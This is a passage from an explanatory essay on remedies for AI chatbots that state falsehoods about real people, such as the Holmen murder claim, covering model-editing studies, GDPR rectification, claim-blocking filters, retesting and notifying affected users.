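AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, limits the damage by allowing only changes that don't overlap with a sample of facts to be preserved. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, retested it on openly available models with 1 to 8 billion weights, much smaller than leading commercial models. They replaced true facts with false ones, then checked how often the model preferred the new answer for the original question and for reworded ones, and whether it still got neighbouring facts right. These are the results for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

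| Edits | New answer preferred | Same, reworded question | Neighbouring facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 89% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 93% | 69% |
| 5,000 | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 61% | 53% |

After 5,000 edits, the model did no better than guessing between two answers. A chatbot with a billion users would reach 5,000 edits if 1 in 200,000 of them asked for a correction. By 10,000 edits, the model's score on a yes/no reading test had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1, and it had become worse at telling which requests to refuse.

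On a second set of questions, 2,000 edits did not damage neighbouring facts in Llama 3 8B, but AlphaEdit largely failed on the Phi-3 and Gemma 2 model families. Some edited models also wrote incoherent text, though Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether the edits or a software bug caused it.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found that edited models often ignore the word "not", a problem that matters even more for false accusations. They tested nine editing methods with edits such as changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. On one dataset, the edited Llama model gave the new answer 96% to 98% of the time, but it also gave that answer 67% to 77% of the time when the prompt said "is not". When the researchers instead taught the model that her mother tongue was *not* English and then asked what her mother tongue was,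 the model answered "English" in 76% to 86% of such cases.

An edit stating that Holmen did not commit murder might therefore teach the model to call him a murderer. The problem was smaller on another dataset, where the "is not" prompts produced the new answer only 4% to 8% of the time. It would be safer to edit in a true statement about what the person did, as a company could for Hood, but there may be nothing suitable to say about a private individual.

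Models also often fail to update related facts after an edit, according to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research. An edited model might say that Holmen has no convictions and still describe his prison sentence. The survey reports that larger models do better. Removing knowledge, which researchers call unlearning, can also damage other knowledge. *PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to predict that damage before anyone changes the model. The published results don't support using edits for thousands of corrections in a model that many people rely on.

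### The European right to rectification

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. A company normally has one month to respond to a request and can take two more if the request is complex. It must also report the correction to everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

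Rectification in a customer database might mean changing an address, but it is less clear what rectification means for a model. noyb's complaint relies on a related rule that companies must take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate. OpenAI warns users that its outputs may be wrong about real people, and noyb treats this as an admission that the company can't comply. Holmen had complained to OpenAI himself but received only a template reply. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. It also suggested a fine, which can be up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

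Holmen does not appear to have a decision yet. In October 2026, almost 19 months after noyb filed the complaint, Jansen wrote that Ireland's regulator was now handling it. noyb had opposed this from the start, arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office had no real control over the model. Jansen also asks whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data, and suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. By that test the murder story probably qualifies, since it gave Holmen's full name and home town and read like a news report.

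### Blocking the claim instead of the name

*Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) starts from American libel law and proposes that a company should block a specific false claim once someone reports it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* describes the steps. An employee checks the complaint, for instance by searching for a quotation the model attributed to a newspaper. If the quotation doesn't exist, the employee adds the claim to a table, and a program checks later outputs against the table before users see them. A company that ignored the complaint would be repeating a statement it knew was false, which Starbuck accuses Google of doing.

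A filter for "convicted of murder" could miss "served 21 years for killing his sons". Volokh accepts that some paraphrases will get through and asks only for reasonable steps. He argues that most of the harm comes from people who just look up a name, and that anyone who works to get around the filter will have reason to doubt the result. Language models are much better at recognising paraphrases than they were in 2023, when he wrote this.

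The filter could also block legitimate text, such as a news report about Holmen's complaint. A classifier that reads the whole sentence should make this mistake less often than a word list. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh warns of a broader danger, that companies afraid of lawsuits may limit what their models say about any real person.

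False complaints are harder to deal with, since people already abuse similar systems. The Volokh Conspiracy reports about 30 libel cases in which the defendant apparently didn't exist. Somebody had invented a person to admit the libel in order to get a court order that could be used to have a page removed from Google. Techdirt describes how copyright complaints led Google to remove from its results a Press Gazette investigation of companies that buy up news brands. A politician could try to hide a real conviction by filing a false complaint.

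Volokh argues that a company shouldn't have to investigate when its model accurately reports an accusation from a credible source. The politician would have to take the matter up with the newspaper. Holmen would succeed because no source says he killed anyone. The rule works less well for a true accusation with little published evidence, such as one that appeared only in a local paper that has since closed. A company that found no source would probably block the accusation.

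Checking complaints also takes time, and AI makes them easier to write. Mehammer (2026) reports in *KI-genererte klager presser Datatilsynet* that nearly half the complaints Norway's data protection authority received in December 2025 were wholly or partly AI-generated. If an AI company received 1,000 complaints a day and each took 25 minutes to check, it would need about 52 people. A large company could afford to hire them, but a start-up might not.

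### A corrections desk for a model

An AI company could handle these remedies much as a newspaper handles corrections. It would need a complaint form that people can use without an account, and a deadline for replying. California gives publishers three weeks, which is too long for a model that may repeat a disputed claim every day. The company could block the claim within a day and lift the block if it finds good evidence that the claim is true.

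Next, the company should test whether the fix worked. As with the podcast scripts, it would need about 300 answers without the accusation to be fairly sure that the model makes the accusation less than 1% of the time. The questions should vary in language and wording (for example, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" and "Why did he go to prison?"), and some should go through the API, which OpenAI's name filter missed. The company should also run the same test before the fix, because if the accusation never appeared then, its absence afterwards proves little. A few questions about namesakes and true facts would show whether the fix blocks too much.

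The company should then repeat the test before each release, because corrections made by fine-tuning or editing the old model's weights may not carry over to a new one. A separate filter will stay in place. Generating 300 answers for each of 10,000 past corrections would produce 3 million outputs, which would cost $30,000 at one cent apiece, plus the cost of a classifier to read them. Testing with the filters off would also show which blocks the new model no longer needs.

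Zittrain argues that an independent party should keep a record of the deliberate changes companies make to their models' outputs. He points to Lumen, a Berkman Klein Center database of legal demands to remove results from Google Search. Lumen doesn't yet cover privacy requests. These are difficult because publicly recording that Holmen is not a murderer would connect his name with murder. A log for AI models could leave out private individuals' names and give only the type of claim, the dates, the remedy and the test results.

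Companies already do some of this. OpenAI has blocked some names and spot-checked others, Google accepts complaints through an online form, and Anthropic changes its models' training or instructions when its staff find a problem. The published accounts of the Hood and Holmen cases do not mention a systematic retest or a message to other users who might have seen the false claims.

### Telling the people who saw the error

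A newspaper can't identify everyone who read Tuesday's front page. But an AI company that stores conversations can often find the users who received a false claim. A program could search for the person's name, and a classifier could pick out the outputs that made the accusation. The company could then put a notice in each of those conversations:

*An earlier answer here said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen was a convicted murderer. This is false. He has no criminal record.*

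Notifying the affected users could do much more good than a correction on page two. If a notice worked as well as the retraction in the CBC experiment and 80% of the affected users saw it, the share who believed the claim would fall from 63% to about 28%. The notice wouldn't reach people who had heard the accusation from those users. Companies that use the model through an API may keep their own records, so they would have to pass the notice on.

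This would reduce users' privacy. The company would have to search private conversations for a named person, which would give it a list of everyone who had asked about him, perhaps including his neighbours and his employer. It would also have a reason to keep conversations longer, which increases the risk of a leak. Mehammer (2026) reports in *Claude-samtaler ble søkbare for alle* that Claude conversations users had shared became searchable on the web in July 2026, and that Norway's data protection authority said Anthropic should have foreseen the risk.

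European law makes this harder, because someone who gets their data corrected can also ask who received the incorrect version. If those recipients include chatbot users, a violent man could file a complaint to find out whether his former partner had asked about him. The company could give him only the number of recipients, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the law.

Notices could also hurt the person they are meant to help, by reminding users of an accusation they had forgotten or never read closely. The company should ask the complainant before sending any. The company also has its own reason to avoid notices, because sending them would create an exact count of the users who received the claim, which a plaintiff like Starbuck could use in court.

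A less intrusive method would be to check old conversations only when users reopen them. A program would compare the conversation with the table of false claims and show a notice if it found a match, without making a list of recipients. Many users never reopen old chats, so they would not see the notice. That is probably acceptable for a wrong job title, but if the model falsely said someone had been convicted of murder, the company should immediately search for the affected users, notify them, and then delete the list.
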